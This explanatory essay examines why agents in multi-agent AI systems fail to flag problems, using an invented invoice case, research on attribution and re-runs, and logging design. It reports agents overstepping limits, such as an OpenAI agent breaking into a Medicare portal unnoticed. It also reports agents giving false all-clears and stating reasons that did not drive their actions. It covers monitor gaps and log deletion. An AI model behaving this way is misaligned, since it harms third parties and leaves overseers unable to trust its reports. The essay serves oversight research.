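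For comparison, Pitre and colleagues examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. But in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones, agents held on to a mistaken view of the question after someone had challenged it.

This supports the idea that how agents respond to an error matters more than the error itself. But the comparison is partly circular, because a debate in which the agents recover from every error is likely to succeed. The researchers also used different prompts to label the two groups, so they interpret only large differences. The labels agreed fairly well with those of human annotators, who checked 200 of the failed debates.

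Wu, Pappu and colleagues distinguished failing to notice a problem from failing to act on it, across many kinds of teamwork. They put 19 models into small teams in which a scripted teammate caused a problem or needed help. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone, so that a failure would reflect its teamwork rather than its ability to do the task. In 46% of 5,415 failed runs, the model had recognised the problem before failing. Among the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share was 62%.

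How often the model had recognised the problem before failing varied widely between kinds of task. When a teammate pressed for something unsafe, hid misconduct or drove a hard bargain, for example, most failures came after the model had recognised the problem. When the task was to take initiative without being asked, the model had recognised the need in only 12% of 872 failures. In a closer study of six models, the model never noticed the need in 88 of 91 such failures. When it did notice, it acted in 73 of 76 runs.

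One of these tasks closely resembles the invoice company's work. The model places orders for a university purchasing team and receives notice that a supplier will raise its prices by 9% on Monday. A colleague on leave has an £18,640 order planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but never opened the queue, so it protected only its own orders. In a similar task at a surgical unit, Opus noticed the problem and Astra didn't.

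Workload also matters. Three models took the initiative less often on busy days (72% of runs) than on quiet ones (92%). In another test, the model had to check its teammates' logs, one of which somebody had altered to hide misconduct. In 74% of runs with 16 teammates, the two Claude models read only some of the logs, missed the alteration and still made a claim about all of them. This never happened with four or fewer teammates. In comparison tests on the same task, the flagship models reported the alteration whenever they opened the altered log. A false all-clear can do more harm than silence, because a coordinator may take it as evidence that someone has checked.

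These results may explain why the studies disagree about whether agents fail to notice problems or fail to act on them. In a debate, or when a teammate makes an improper request, the problem is already part of the conversation, and the agent only has to respond well. When nobody has raised the problem, the agent first has to look for it. Nothing in the story of invoice 17 suggests that anyone asked the agents about a second payment, so their situation was probably more like the initiative tasks than the debates.

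Even agents that work alone sometimes fail to use facts they have. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personal assistants over 60 simulated days. In 35.5% of the failures for which the model's input was stored, the last input before the deadline still contained the key facts. After one assistant's request was rejected, it wrote in its notes that it had to wait for another record. The rejection hadn't required this, but the assistant was still waiting days later. An agent's failure to act on evidence therefore doesn't by itself show that it was relying on its teammates.

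### Five kinds of silence

The table groups the findings into five kinds of silence. The examples in the second column are invented, and in each one, the invoice company's log would have no flag for invoice 17.

| Kind of silence | Possible case at the invoice company | Evidence from the studies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never saw the problem | The intake agent registered the invoice and saw no payments | Most sepsis teams in Srinivasan and colleagues discovered no harm |
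| It saw the evidence and said nothing | The payments agent had both payments in its input | 41 of 95 runs in Wang and colleagues |
| It mentioned the problem and carried on | The reviewer noted two equal payments and approved both | 19 of the same 95 runs |
| It flagged the problem and others ignored it | The reviewer sent the coordinator a message, and the coordinator closed the case | Agents ignored a correction or warning in 494 of 3,211 debates in Pitre and colleagues |
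| The harness cut it off | The coordinator's run crashed before it could read the message | 26 of 58 Magentic-One runs |

The categories apply to individual agents, so one run can contain several. Some can be divided further. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 ways in which agents with private information fail to work together. In one, a "silent lead" never sees the evidence it needs because it never contacts the agent that holds it. In another, an agent has every premise of a contradiction in its own records but never draws the conclusion.

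The counts can't be added up or compared directly, because the studies define their categories differently. Wu, Pappu and colleagues say that a model "missed" a problem if the model never named it, whether it read the file without comment or never opened it. The annotation rules of Srinivasan and colleagues use "silent passthrough" both for agents that saw harm and said nothing and for agents that expressed concern but took no action.

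The second kind is the hardest to establish. With texts from GAIA and no auditors, GPT-5.4 answered all of Shehata and Li's puzzles correctly but, in its written reasoning, cited almost none of the facts it must have used. If the second payment doesn't appear in the payments agent's trace, the agent may have overlooked it or noticed it without writing it down.

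## Do the records of agent runs hold what a why-not question needs?

Agents can notice things that never appear in their traces. This problem did not arise for Y!, the system that traces absences in networks, because a switch does what its flow table specifies. Y! depends on five things, and agent systems provide them unevenly:

| What Y! needs | In a network | In a system of agents |
|---|---|---|
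| A complete log | An entry for every tuple that appears or disappears | Usually messages, tool calls and outputs |
| Known rules | The control program or routing protocol | Known for the harness, unknown for the model |
| A finite list of possible senders | Neighbours, or nodes with a matching rule | A roster, which changes if agents can start other agents |
| A bound on delay | The longest time a message can travel | None, unless the run ends or someone sets a deadline |
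| A statement of what was expected | The operator's question | Often only an instruction such as "flag anything suspicious" |

### Rules for the software, none for the model

Y! explains an absence by applying rules backwards to find the conditions that failed. A language model computes its output from its input using billions of numbers learned in training, and these don't divide into conditions that an investigator could mark as met or unmet. An investigator can run the model forwards on any input, but can't work back from flag(payments, 17) to the facts that would have led to it. Most models also generate text partly at random, so the same input could lead to a flag in one run and not in the next.

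The agents' instructions don't solve this. A rule that states what the company expects of the reviewer would wrongly predict a flag for invoice 17. The rule can therefore show that the reviewer didn't do what was expected, but not why.

The harness is different. It decides which agent receives a message, which tools an agent may use, how high a risk score must be to trigger an alert, and whether a mute list blocks that alert. An engineer can read these rules. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, presents a harness that works much like an operating system for agents. It carries out an action only if six conditions hold, which could be written like this:

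`admit(P,R) :- live(P), capability(P,R), within_task(P,R), approved(P,R), within_budget(P,R), primitive(R)`

The agent's process must be running and have permission for the request. The request must stay within the task's limits and the budget, a policy or a human must approve it, and it must go through one of the functions that the harness controls. If the payments agent had tried to flag invoice 17 and the harness had refused, the database methods could identify which conditions failed. In Zhang's tests, there were 0 wrongful refusals out of 119.

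A why-not explanation for a system of agents can therefore follow the harness's rules until it reaches a model's decision. Sometimes the explanation ends before it reaches one, for instance when the harness never delivered the invoice to the agent.

### What current systems record

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV, a standard for describing how data came about, to cover AI agents. For every call to a language model, the system records the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings, and links these to the tool that made the call and the data it used.

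They demonstrated it on a workflow modelled on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, an agent compares simulated options and chooses how to print the next one. A bad choice can affect all later layers, so engineers need to trace a surprising decision back to its prompt.

All five example queries start from something that exists, such as a decision or a piece of faulty data. The recording code runs when a tool runs, so a tool that no agent calls leaves no record. But the stored prompts could show whether the second payment was in the payments agent's input. The system also registers an agent when its tool server starts, which could help an investigator compile a roster that includes agents that never acted. Souza and colleagues give no figures for the overhead of recording.

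Many agent systems keep only a chronological log. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a provenance graph from such logs afterwards. It links an earlier output to a later tool call if the call's arguments contain an identifier from that output, such as a filename or web address. It stores weaker matches as candidates, and a language model can propose corrections. The graph keeps these three kinds of link distinct, so a reader can see which are guesses.

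If the payments agent had looked up both payments with a tool and then done nothing about them, the lookup would appear in the graph as an output that no later call used. Such outputs would be a good place to look for evidence that an agent ignored. However, an agent may have used an output without repeating its identifier, so a missing link doesn't prove that the agent ignored it. Wu, Castelo and colleagues have annotated 234 links in 10 traces by hand to measure how many links their method gets right, but have published only that the first results are promising.

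AgentTrails also has a table that counts how often each run called each tool. If the flagging tool has a column, a run that never called it gets a zero, which explicitly records the absence. But if the columns included only tools used in at least one run, a tool that no run called would be missing from the table, just as the silent agents were missing from the table of flags.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works relevant to tracing agent runs. Its framework adds a "candidate" link to a graph when content may have flowed into a claim but the trace doesn't record whether the content supports or contradicts it. A reader can then find claims whose support nobody has established. This works for claims that agents made, but the graph can't represent a warning that no agent gave.

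Wang, Zhang and colleagues also distinguish how a record came about from how well it is protected against later changes. Few of the works they surveyed reported traces that would reveal tampering. They collected the surveyed works by following citations from 15 starting points, and they warn that a system's absence from their tables is not evidence that no such system exists.

Of these systems, Agent libOS marks missing evidence most clearly. It records its intended action before sending a request to an outside service, and records the outcome afterwards. If it crashes in between, the outcome stays "unknown". After a restart, it may ask the service for a receipt if the service's interface allows this. It must not treat a missing reply as proof that nothing happened, or simply repeat the request.

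Suppose the invoice company's software had sent an escalation to an outside ticketing service just before a crash. A log that contained only completed actions would have no entry for it, and a closed-world query would wrongly return that nobody had escalated the case. If the log recorded the attempt and marked its outcome as unknown, the investigator would know to check with the ticketing service.

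### Three absences that look alike

The log may contain no flag from the reviewer because the reviewer never raised one, because the system failed to record it, or because someone deleted the record. Under the closed-world assumption, we would conclude in all three cases that the reviewer raised no flag.

The second has happened on a large scale. OpenAI's API customers can consult audit logs, which record events such as the creation of an access key or the removal of a user. According to an incident report by OpenAI, the company split a large service into smaller ones in November 2025 and set one variable incorrectly, so the logs lost events of 18 types. An unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring, and no alert was set up to detect a fall in the number of entries. OpenAI learned of the gap from customers in February 2026, and then fixed the fault in less than two and a half hours.

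During those months, a query about who had deleted a key could have returned no results even though someone had deleted it. OpenAI restored many of the entries from other databases, but the record of who made each change is permanently lost. For six of the event types, it could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. It now monitors the number of entries of each type for unexpected drops. It is also updating its own databases to store who changed each item, as a second source if the logs lose entries again. These logs record account changes, not agent traces, but a similar fault at the invoice company could make it look as if no agent had flagged anything.

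Detecting deletions requires other precautions. Zhang acknowledges that an administrator with direct access to the database can alter Agent libOS's records. If the system numbers its entries, a deletion from the middle of the log leaves a gap. An administrator could renumber the later entries, but if each entry also contains a checksum of the one before, they would have to recalculate every later checksum. Cutting off the end of the log leaves no gap, so another machine should keep a copy of the latest number and checksum. These precautions don't recover a deleted entry, and they don't help if the entry never reached the log.

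Agent traces can contain more than one copy of a tool call, because a model usually receives its earlier tool calls again as part of its next input. If the company stores complete prompts, a flag that is missing from the tool log may still appear in the reviewer's next prompt.

An investigator can also write the uncertainty into the query. Suppose the recording software for each agent sends a signal every minute, and recording(A) is true only if all of agent A's signals arrived that week:

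`silent(A,C) :- received(A,C), recording(A), not flag(A,C)`

`unknown(A,C) :- received(A,C), not recording(A), not flag(A,C)`

The second rule still applies the closed-world assumption to the signals, but a mistake there does less harm. If a signal is lost, the query classifies the agent as unknown instead of silent. The rules don't detect deleted flags, so the investigator still needs the numbers or checksums to find those.

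### Records to keep before anything goes wrong

The systems above already store some of what an investigator would need to explain an absence. The company would have to arrange for the rest in advance:

| Record | What it could show about invoice 17 |
|---|---|
| The complete input of every model call | Whether an agent had both payments in front of it |
| The tools described to the agent and the actions it was permitted to take | Whether it could have raised a flag |
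| Alerts that the harness suppressed or ranked low, with the reason | Whether there was a warning that no human saw |
| Duties with deadlines | Which agent should have acted, and by when |
| Regular signals from each monitor | Whether the monitor was running |

The second row needs two lists because the tools a model can see may differ from the actions its process is allowed to perform. Agent libOS, for example, separates the two. An agent may see a tool that it isn't permitted to use. It may also be permitted to raise flags but never have been given a description of the flagging tool, in which case its failure to raise one would be little evidence about its judgement.

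A log can easily omit suppressed alerts. Suppose a monitor gives invoice 17 a risk score of 0.68 and the harness sends alerts only from 0.7. Unless the harness also logs lower scores, the log looks the same as if the monitor had found nothing. Similarly, if a human reads the top 20 alerts each day and an alert ranks 31st, the log should contain the ranking as well as the alert.

A deadline serves the same purpose as Y!'s bound on delay. Without one, an agent that hasn't flagged invoice 17 by Friday might still do so on Monday. If the reviewer has one day to flag a double payment, the harness can add an entry to the record if no flag has arrived by the end of that day. An investigator can then start from that entry.

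Regular signals show that a monitor was running, but a monitor can run for weeks while reading the wrong folder. Each signal is more useful if it lists the records the monitor has checked since the previous signal.

Storing complete inputs can be expensive because each input repeats most of the previous one. If a run makes 100 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to the history, the inputs add up to about 10 million tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. A system can avoid most of the repetition by storing each section of text once and recording which sections each input contained. Having software check runs as they happen costs more. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI put the compute overhead of the new monitoring it described in August at about 20%.

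### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government learned of it in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

OpenAI was running the agent internally and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it got into the portal of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. (Some accounts give the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.) The delay that followed had four parts, shown here in Australian time:

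| Period | What did not happen | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August at the latest | OpenAI did not notice the breach | It was unaware until it reviewed past runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI did not inform Australia | It wanted to establish more facts first |
| 10 to 11 September | Services Australia did not see OpenAI's email | Staff checked the inbox once a day |
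| 11 to about 19 September | The Prime Minister's office did not hear of it | Staff were checking the report until at least 15 September |

The first period most resembles the case of invoice 17, and the published accounts explain it least. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini (*OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026) that the company had not known about the breach until its review in August. Forlini adds that OpenAI blamed poor monitoring and alarms for its late discovery of another breach, at the AI company Hugging Face in July. The same weakness may explain the Medicare case, but Forlini doesn't quote OpenAI as saying so.

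Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It doesn't specify which safeguards were missing or whether any would have raised an alarm. Neither Forlini nor Information Age reports whether a monitor was checking the June run, or whether it produced an alert that someone muted or ranked too low. Both describe a single agent, so it is also unclear whether another agent could have reported it.

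OpenAI evidently still had records of what the agent had done. Its email of 10 September described how the agent had made the server carry out instructions, read parts of program files, and created a small test file. Ordinary provenance was enough to reconstruct the break-in, but not to explain why nobody had noticed it for almost two months.

Services Australia had not reported the breach either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The article doesn't say whether the portal failed to record the intrusion or nobody checked its records.

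The email also said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But an iTnews headline, *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*, says it had. Whatever those credentials were, it was not safe to conclude from "no evidence" in September that the agent hadn't accessed any.

For the second period, at least, Kwon gave the inquiry an explanation from within the company, saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had since learned to share even partial information. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have notified the government more promptly. Information Age doesn't report whether anyone at OpenAI had argued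 for doing so. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents. A deadline of three days, for example, would have expired by 15 August.

The explanation for the third period is incomplete. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, 10 September, and staff found it in a "daily sweep" at 2:12 p.m. on Friday. A daily check should normally have found it on Thursday, but Information Age reports only that the email went unnoticed that day. Staff may have done Thursday's check before the email arrived, overlooked the email, or skipped the check. If they recorded each check and the messages they read, those records could show which happened.

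The fourth period includes a weekend and several rounds of technical checks. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post relaying reporting by the *Guardian*, adds that Services Australia informed Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details a week later, although the email had offered a briefing.

According to Information Age, OpenAI's models are reviewing about 50 petabytes of its old records for other incidents, using around 7,000 GPUs and costing more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The search can find more agent actions, but it can show why no alarm followed only if OpenAI also recorded what its monitors checked and which alerts they suppressed.

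## Can re-running a failed case show what would have made an agent speak up?

Even complete records wouldn't show what would have made the reviewer flag invoice 17, so an investigator has to rerun the case with something changed. Most research on doing this with agents is about failure attribution, which means naming the agent and step held responsible for a failed run.

Much of that research uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs, including the Magentic-One runs that a content filter cut short. Experts read each log and agreed on who was responsible and when. They were looking for the decisive error, which Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define as an agent and a step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts:

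`t* = the earliest step at which correcting the action makes the run succeed`

`a* = the agent that acted at step t*`

The table shows how often different methods matched the experts, according to Liao and colleagues:

| Method | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| One prompt with the whole log | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
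| CHIEF | 72% | 29% | 69% | 46% |
| EMFA | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

CHIEF and EMFA, both from 2026, first work out which steps used information from which others. EMFA, Liao and colleagues' method, then selects up to four candidates and, without re-running anything, asks a language model whether correcting each would have prevented the failure. The EMFA results come from GPT-4o, an older model. Three newer open-weight models found fewer of the right steps, but the researchers did not test the strongest current models.

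Part of the difficulty is that Who&When's logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases a developer could not reliably find the error from outputs alone. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with full inputs. The best method that only read the logs found the right step in 30% of these cases, and in 17% when it was not given the inputs and the description of the system. Letting the method also re-run the system to test its candidates raised its success rate from 30% to 33%, or about seven more cases.

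Even experts with full logs disagree. Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.64 for steps before discussing their choices, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### An error without a step

Liao and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each step, so every candidate is something an agent did. If the coordinator had never called the reviewer, the log would contain no reviewer step to correct, and the reviewer's silence would not be among the candidates. The method could only select another agent's step, such as the coordinator's decision to close the case, though that might be the best place for a repair.

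If an agent did act but never sent a message, the investigator can replace one of its actions with the missing message, but there may be many actions to choose from. At the invoice company, any agent's flag brings in a human, so replacing the first action in the whole run with a flag on invoice 17 would count as a successful correction. The decisive agent would then be whichever one acted first, even if it had no reason for suspicion.

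Chen and colleagues' definition takes roles into account. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier that is supposed to catch such errors misses it two steps later, they attribute the failure to the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until then. An investigator can therefore hold an agent responsible for something it failed to do, but must first know what the agent was supposed to do.

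*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) looks for an error first and then for the agents responsible. A language model receives the log of the whole run and a hypothesis such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements". It classifies the hypothesis as supported, contradicted or unclear, and picks one or more of the listed agents only if the hypothesis is supported. An investigator could use the same method to test "no agent reported the double payment" and then name all four agents. However, someone has to put that error on the list beforehand, and the method relies on reading the log without re-running the case to check the result.

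The most direct treatment of an unsent message is in Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*. One of the error types they study is "information withholding", in which an agent fails to share something that another agent needs. Their repair works as follows:

1. A language model identifies the withheld information and why the other agent needed it.
2. It rewrites the step to include that information. It must not add anything that was unavailable to the agent.
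3. A second call to a model checks that the error is gone.
4. The run continues from the rewritten step, and another call checks whether a later error has disappeared.

To re-run a failed case, someone first has to locate the omission. GPT-4o could assign a step in the run to only 57% of the cases of withheld information, the lowest share among 13 error types. Missing or incorrect verification, which can also be an omission, was easier to place, at 87%. A run often has an obvious point at which an agent should check its result, but the agent could have passed on information at many points.

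Simulating the continuation is also a weakness. The runs with withheld information were recorded conversations that Hou and colleagues could not execute again, so they used GPT-4o to write what the agents would have said next. In about 70% of these trials, the model that compared the continuations could not determine whether the later error would have occurred. The figure was 10% in another set of runs, where the researchers could restart the actual agent. GPT-4o's continuation is only a prediction, and the payments agent might have behaved differently.

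### Replacing one action

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test diagnoses by running the original agent again. The agent works in the simulated back office of an online shop, where it issues refunds, cancels orders and corrects stock records. Another model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action. The test then has three steps:

1. Software restores the state before the chosen step by repeating all the earlier actions. It checks that every result matches the recording exactly.
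2. It carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone. It does this five times.
3. It does the same five times with the agent's original action, as a placebo.

The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the difference in success:

`causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action`

The placebo is essential because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. The researchers selected cases that failed consistently when restarted from an early point, yet 27.7% of runs succeeded when restarted from random steps with nothing changed.

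Grok 4.7 did best of 13 models on 62 failures, with a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired. Some diagnoses made outcomes worse. In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund and all five continuations failed, whereas three of five had succeeded with the original action.

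Many of the failures were omissions. In 17 of the 33 cases that involved images, the agent had never opened an attachment. These cases were easier to repair than those in which it had looked at the images, with average gains of 50 and 28 points respectively. Two models that can't process images did well on these cases, because a model can write an instruction to open an attachment without seeing it. In another group of cases, the agent left out a single action at the end. Models that replaced the agent's final step, in which it had often declared the task complete, succeeded 90% of the time.

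So a re-run can test an omission if the agent acted at a point where the missing action could have gone. But each of these runs had only one agent, and the replacement had to be one of its own actions, so the test doesn't cover an agent that should have joined the run and never did.

Agreeing with other models about which step was faulty is also different from repairing it. GPT-6 Astra chose the step that most other models had chosen in 87% of cases, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth in causal repair. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair need not correct the earliest cause.

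A good diagnosis afterwards also doesn't show that a model would have spoken up in time. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45 points when it knew that a run had failed, but only 31 when it watched the same runs unfold without knowing the outcome and could replace one action before it happened. The other three models in this comparison showed no significant difference.

### Chance successes

Because agents' outputs vary, one successful re-run proves little. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) reports that DoVer, a debugging method, accepts a change if it succeeds in at least two of three re-runs. If a change had no effect and each re-run had a 27.7% chance of succeeding anyway, DoVer would still accept the change about 19% of the time. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that turned 42.7% of failed runs into "validated minimal repairs", validating some by re-running them and others by predicting the outcome. Canale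 and Soulis note that none of the replay methods they reviewed, including this one, reports a paired placebo, so it is unclear how many of those runs would have succeeded without the repair.

Searching for the earliest successful correction makes the problem worse. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels failed runs by correcting one step after another, from the first, until a re-run succeeds. A language model given the right answer proposes each correction, and the published algorithm makes one attempt per step. If every re-run had a 10% chance of succeeding regardless of the correction, the search would stop by luck within the first ten steps 65% of the time, and would often select a step that was too early.

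Zhang and colleagues also deliberately damage successful runs, so that they know which step caused the failure. A researcher could create a known omission in the same way, by taking a run in which one agent's warning led another to raise a flag and deleting the warning. The researcher could then check whether an attribution method identifies the missing warning.

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) object in *Who Broke the System?* that re-runs are unstable because changing one step also changes later prompts, tool results and how agents coordinate. Their method uses language models to reason about what a correction would have done, without carrying it out. This avoids the instability but does not measure the correction's effect.

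The alternative is to accept that results vary and measure how often each one occurs. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes five ways to intervene at a step: let the model choose again, force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the earlier messages, or replace the model. The software runs the case many times after each intervention and compares the outcomes. For a missing flag, the effect of restoring a warning would be:

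`effect = P(flag with the warning) − P(flag without the warning)`

The simplest intervention is to let the model choose again, which shows whether an agent's silence was typical or due to chance. But choosing again at an early step also changes everything that follows, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which another choice still makes a clear difference.

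This doesn't work well when several steps together cause a failure. If a run fails only when two agents both make a mistake, correcting either one prevents the failure, so each appears fully responsible. Similarly, if every agent were certain to flag the invoice on a second attempt, each of the four silences would appear fully responsible, as in their responsibility scores. Shah also calculates Shapley values, which average a step's effect over all combinations of the other steps and would give each silence 1/4. They still can't include an agent that was never called, because it has no step to repeat.

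Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known causes. In one, two steps had to go wrong together for the failure to occur. The method gave those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step a value of about zero.

### Keeping everything else the same

Comparing a re-run with the original run is reliable only if the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed script instead of a language model. Five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed. The saved state didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers, so different calls failed after the restart. When the researchers saved that position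 too, the differences disappeared.

An investigator who compared only the copies would have concluded that the restoration was exact. Comparing only the final results would also have missed the problem, because they were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing restored runs with the original before changing anything.

They also point out that an error may already have had real-world effects. If an investigator restored a warning to the payments agent's messages after the agent had paid the invoice, the agent would have a clear warning in its history but the money would already be gone, a situation that never arose. To find out what the warning would have prevented, the investigator has to restart the case from before the payment.

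Re-runs need similar care with tools. Hou and colleagues kept every tool result from the original run, which isolates the effect on an agent's reasoning. But if the payments agent responded to a warning by looking up earlier payments, the recording might contain no result for that lookup. A test with working tools could supply one, but the bank would have to be simulated, because 40 re-runs could otherwise pay invoice 17 another 40 times. Shah's method likewise excludes real tools with side effects.

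The model may also have changed. Even with the same version and settings, a hosted model can give different outputs because of how the provider batches requests. If the provider has withdrawn the version, a re-run can only show what its successor would do. Canale and Soulis encountered this kind of difference when they tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had produced 21 reliably recurring failures on 20 tasks, but Qwen produced none in 210 attempts at 70 tasks, including those 20. An investigator who re-ran the DeepSeek failures with Qwen might have concluded that almost any change fixed them.

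### Invoice 17 explained

The following solution to the case of invoice 17 is invented, including its numbers. Suppose the company stored every agent's complete input. The records show that on Wednesday the supplier sent another copy of the invoice, with a warning that it was a duplicate and that nobody should pay it again. This is what the four agents did:

- Intake read the email and registered the copy, but dropped the warning from its summary.
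- Payments received only the summary and paid the invoice on Thursday.
- The reviewer read the original email and noted the warning. It approved the case anyway, writing that its brief covered only the format of documents.
- The coordinator saw only the approval and closed the case.

The harness had given all four agents the flagging tool and permission to use it, and nobody had muted the case.

The log establishes that the payments agent never received the warning, but not whether it would have acted on it. The investigator restores the agent's input from just before Thursday's payment and connects it to a simulated bank. The same version of the model then handles the case 20 times with the original summary and 20 times with the warning restored:

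| Input | Re-runs with a flag | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 1 of 20 | 1% to 24% |
| Summary with the warning | 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |

A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying probability. If p is the share of re-runs with a flag, n is the number of re-runs and z is 1.96, its limits are:

`( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )`

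The warning raised the share of flags by 65 percentage points. A standard method for combining the two intervals gives a range of 36 to 81 points for this difference, so chance is a poor explanation. The missing warning made the payments agent much less likely to flag the invoice. But the agent still said nothing in six of the 20 re-runs in which it had the warning, so the investigator can't conclude that the warning would certainly have made it speak up on Thursday.

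The result also depends on exactly what the investigator added. Any unusual sentence might make the agent more careful, so the investigator could run a third group with a harmless sentence of the same length, one of the controls that Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose. The apparent source of the warning could matter too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared among their own thoughts. A warning in intake's summary might therefore produce a different number of flags than the same warning in the supplier's email.

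In every re-run, the investigator should record whether the agent flagged the invoice and whether it paid. The payment tool doesn't check for escalations, so the agent could flag the invoice and pay it anyway. It could also refuse to pay without raising a flag. Counting flags therefore doesn't show whether the company would have kept its money.

### The reviewer's own explanation

The reason in the reviewer's note may not be why the reviewer stayed silent. Shehata and Li's experiment showed that a model can use facts without mentioning them, and a model can also write a reason that had no influence on what it did. The reviewer might have approved the case because it usually approves cases, then written a justification that fitted its brief.

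The investigator can test the stated reason by changing the reviewer's instructions. If the reviewer flags the invoice much more often when its instructions also cover duplicate payments, the narrower instructions probably helped keep it silent. If it still approves the invoice, the stated reason is at best incomplete. Asking the reviewer why it approved the invoice would only produce another explanation to test.

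The branches of the explanation therefore need different kinds of evidence:

| Question | What can settle it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could all four agents have raised a flag? | The log | Yes |
| Did the payments agent or the coordinator receive the warning? | The log | No |
| Did the reviewer notice the warning? | The log | Yes, because it wrote a note |
| Would the warning have made the payments agent more likely to flag the invoice? | Re-runs | Yes, 14 of 20 against 1 of 20 |
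| Did the narrow brief keep the reviewer silent? | Re-runs with a broader brief | Unknown |
| Would the coordinator have flagged the case if it had seen the reviewer's note? | Re-runs with the note added | Unknown |
| Should intake have passed on the warning? | A judgment about duty | Depends on what the company expected of its summaries |
| Should the reviewer have looked beyond its brief? | A judgment about duty | Depends on what counts as its job |

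The last question is difficult because the company created the reviewer to compare payments with orders, but its brief mentioned only format. If the brief defines the job, the reviewer did what it was told, and whoever wrote the brief is at fault. But the reviewer noticed the kind of problem it was created to catch and let it pass, so it failed if its job was to serve that purpose.

Failure attribution also requires this choice. Under the usual definition, the decisive error would be intake's summary if a correction that led to a flag in only 70% of the re-runs counts as turning the failure into a success. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, it would be the reviewer's approval if the reviewer was responsible for catching duplicate payments, and intake's summary if not. Giving the reviewer a broader brief might make it flag the invoice in every re-run, but that wouldn't show whether it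 should have flagged the invoice under the old brief.
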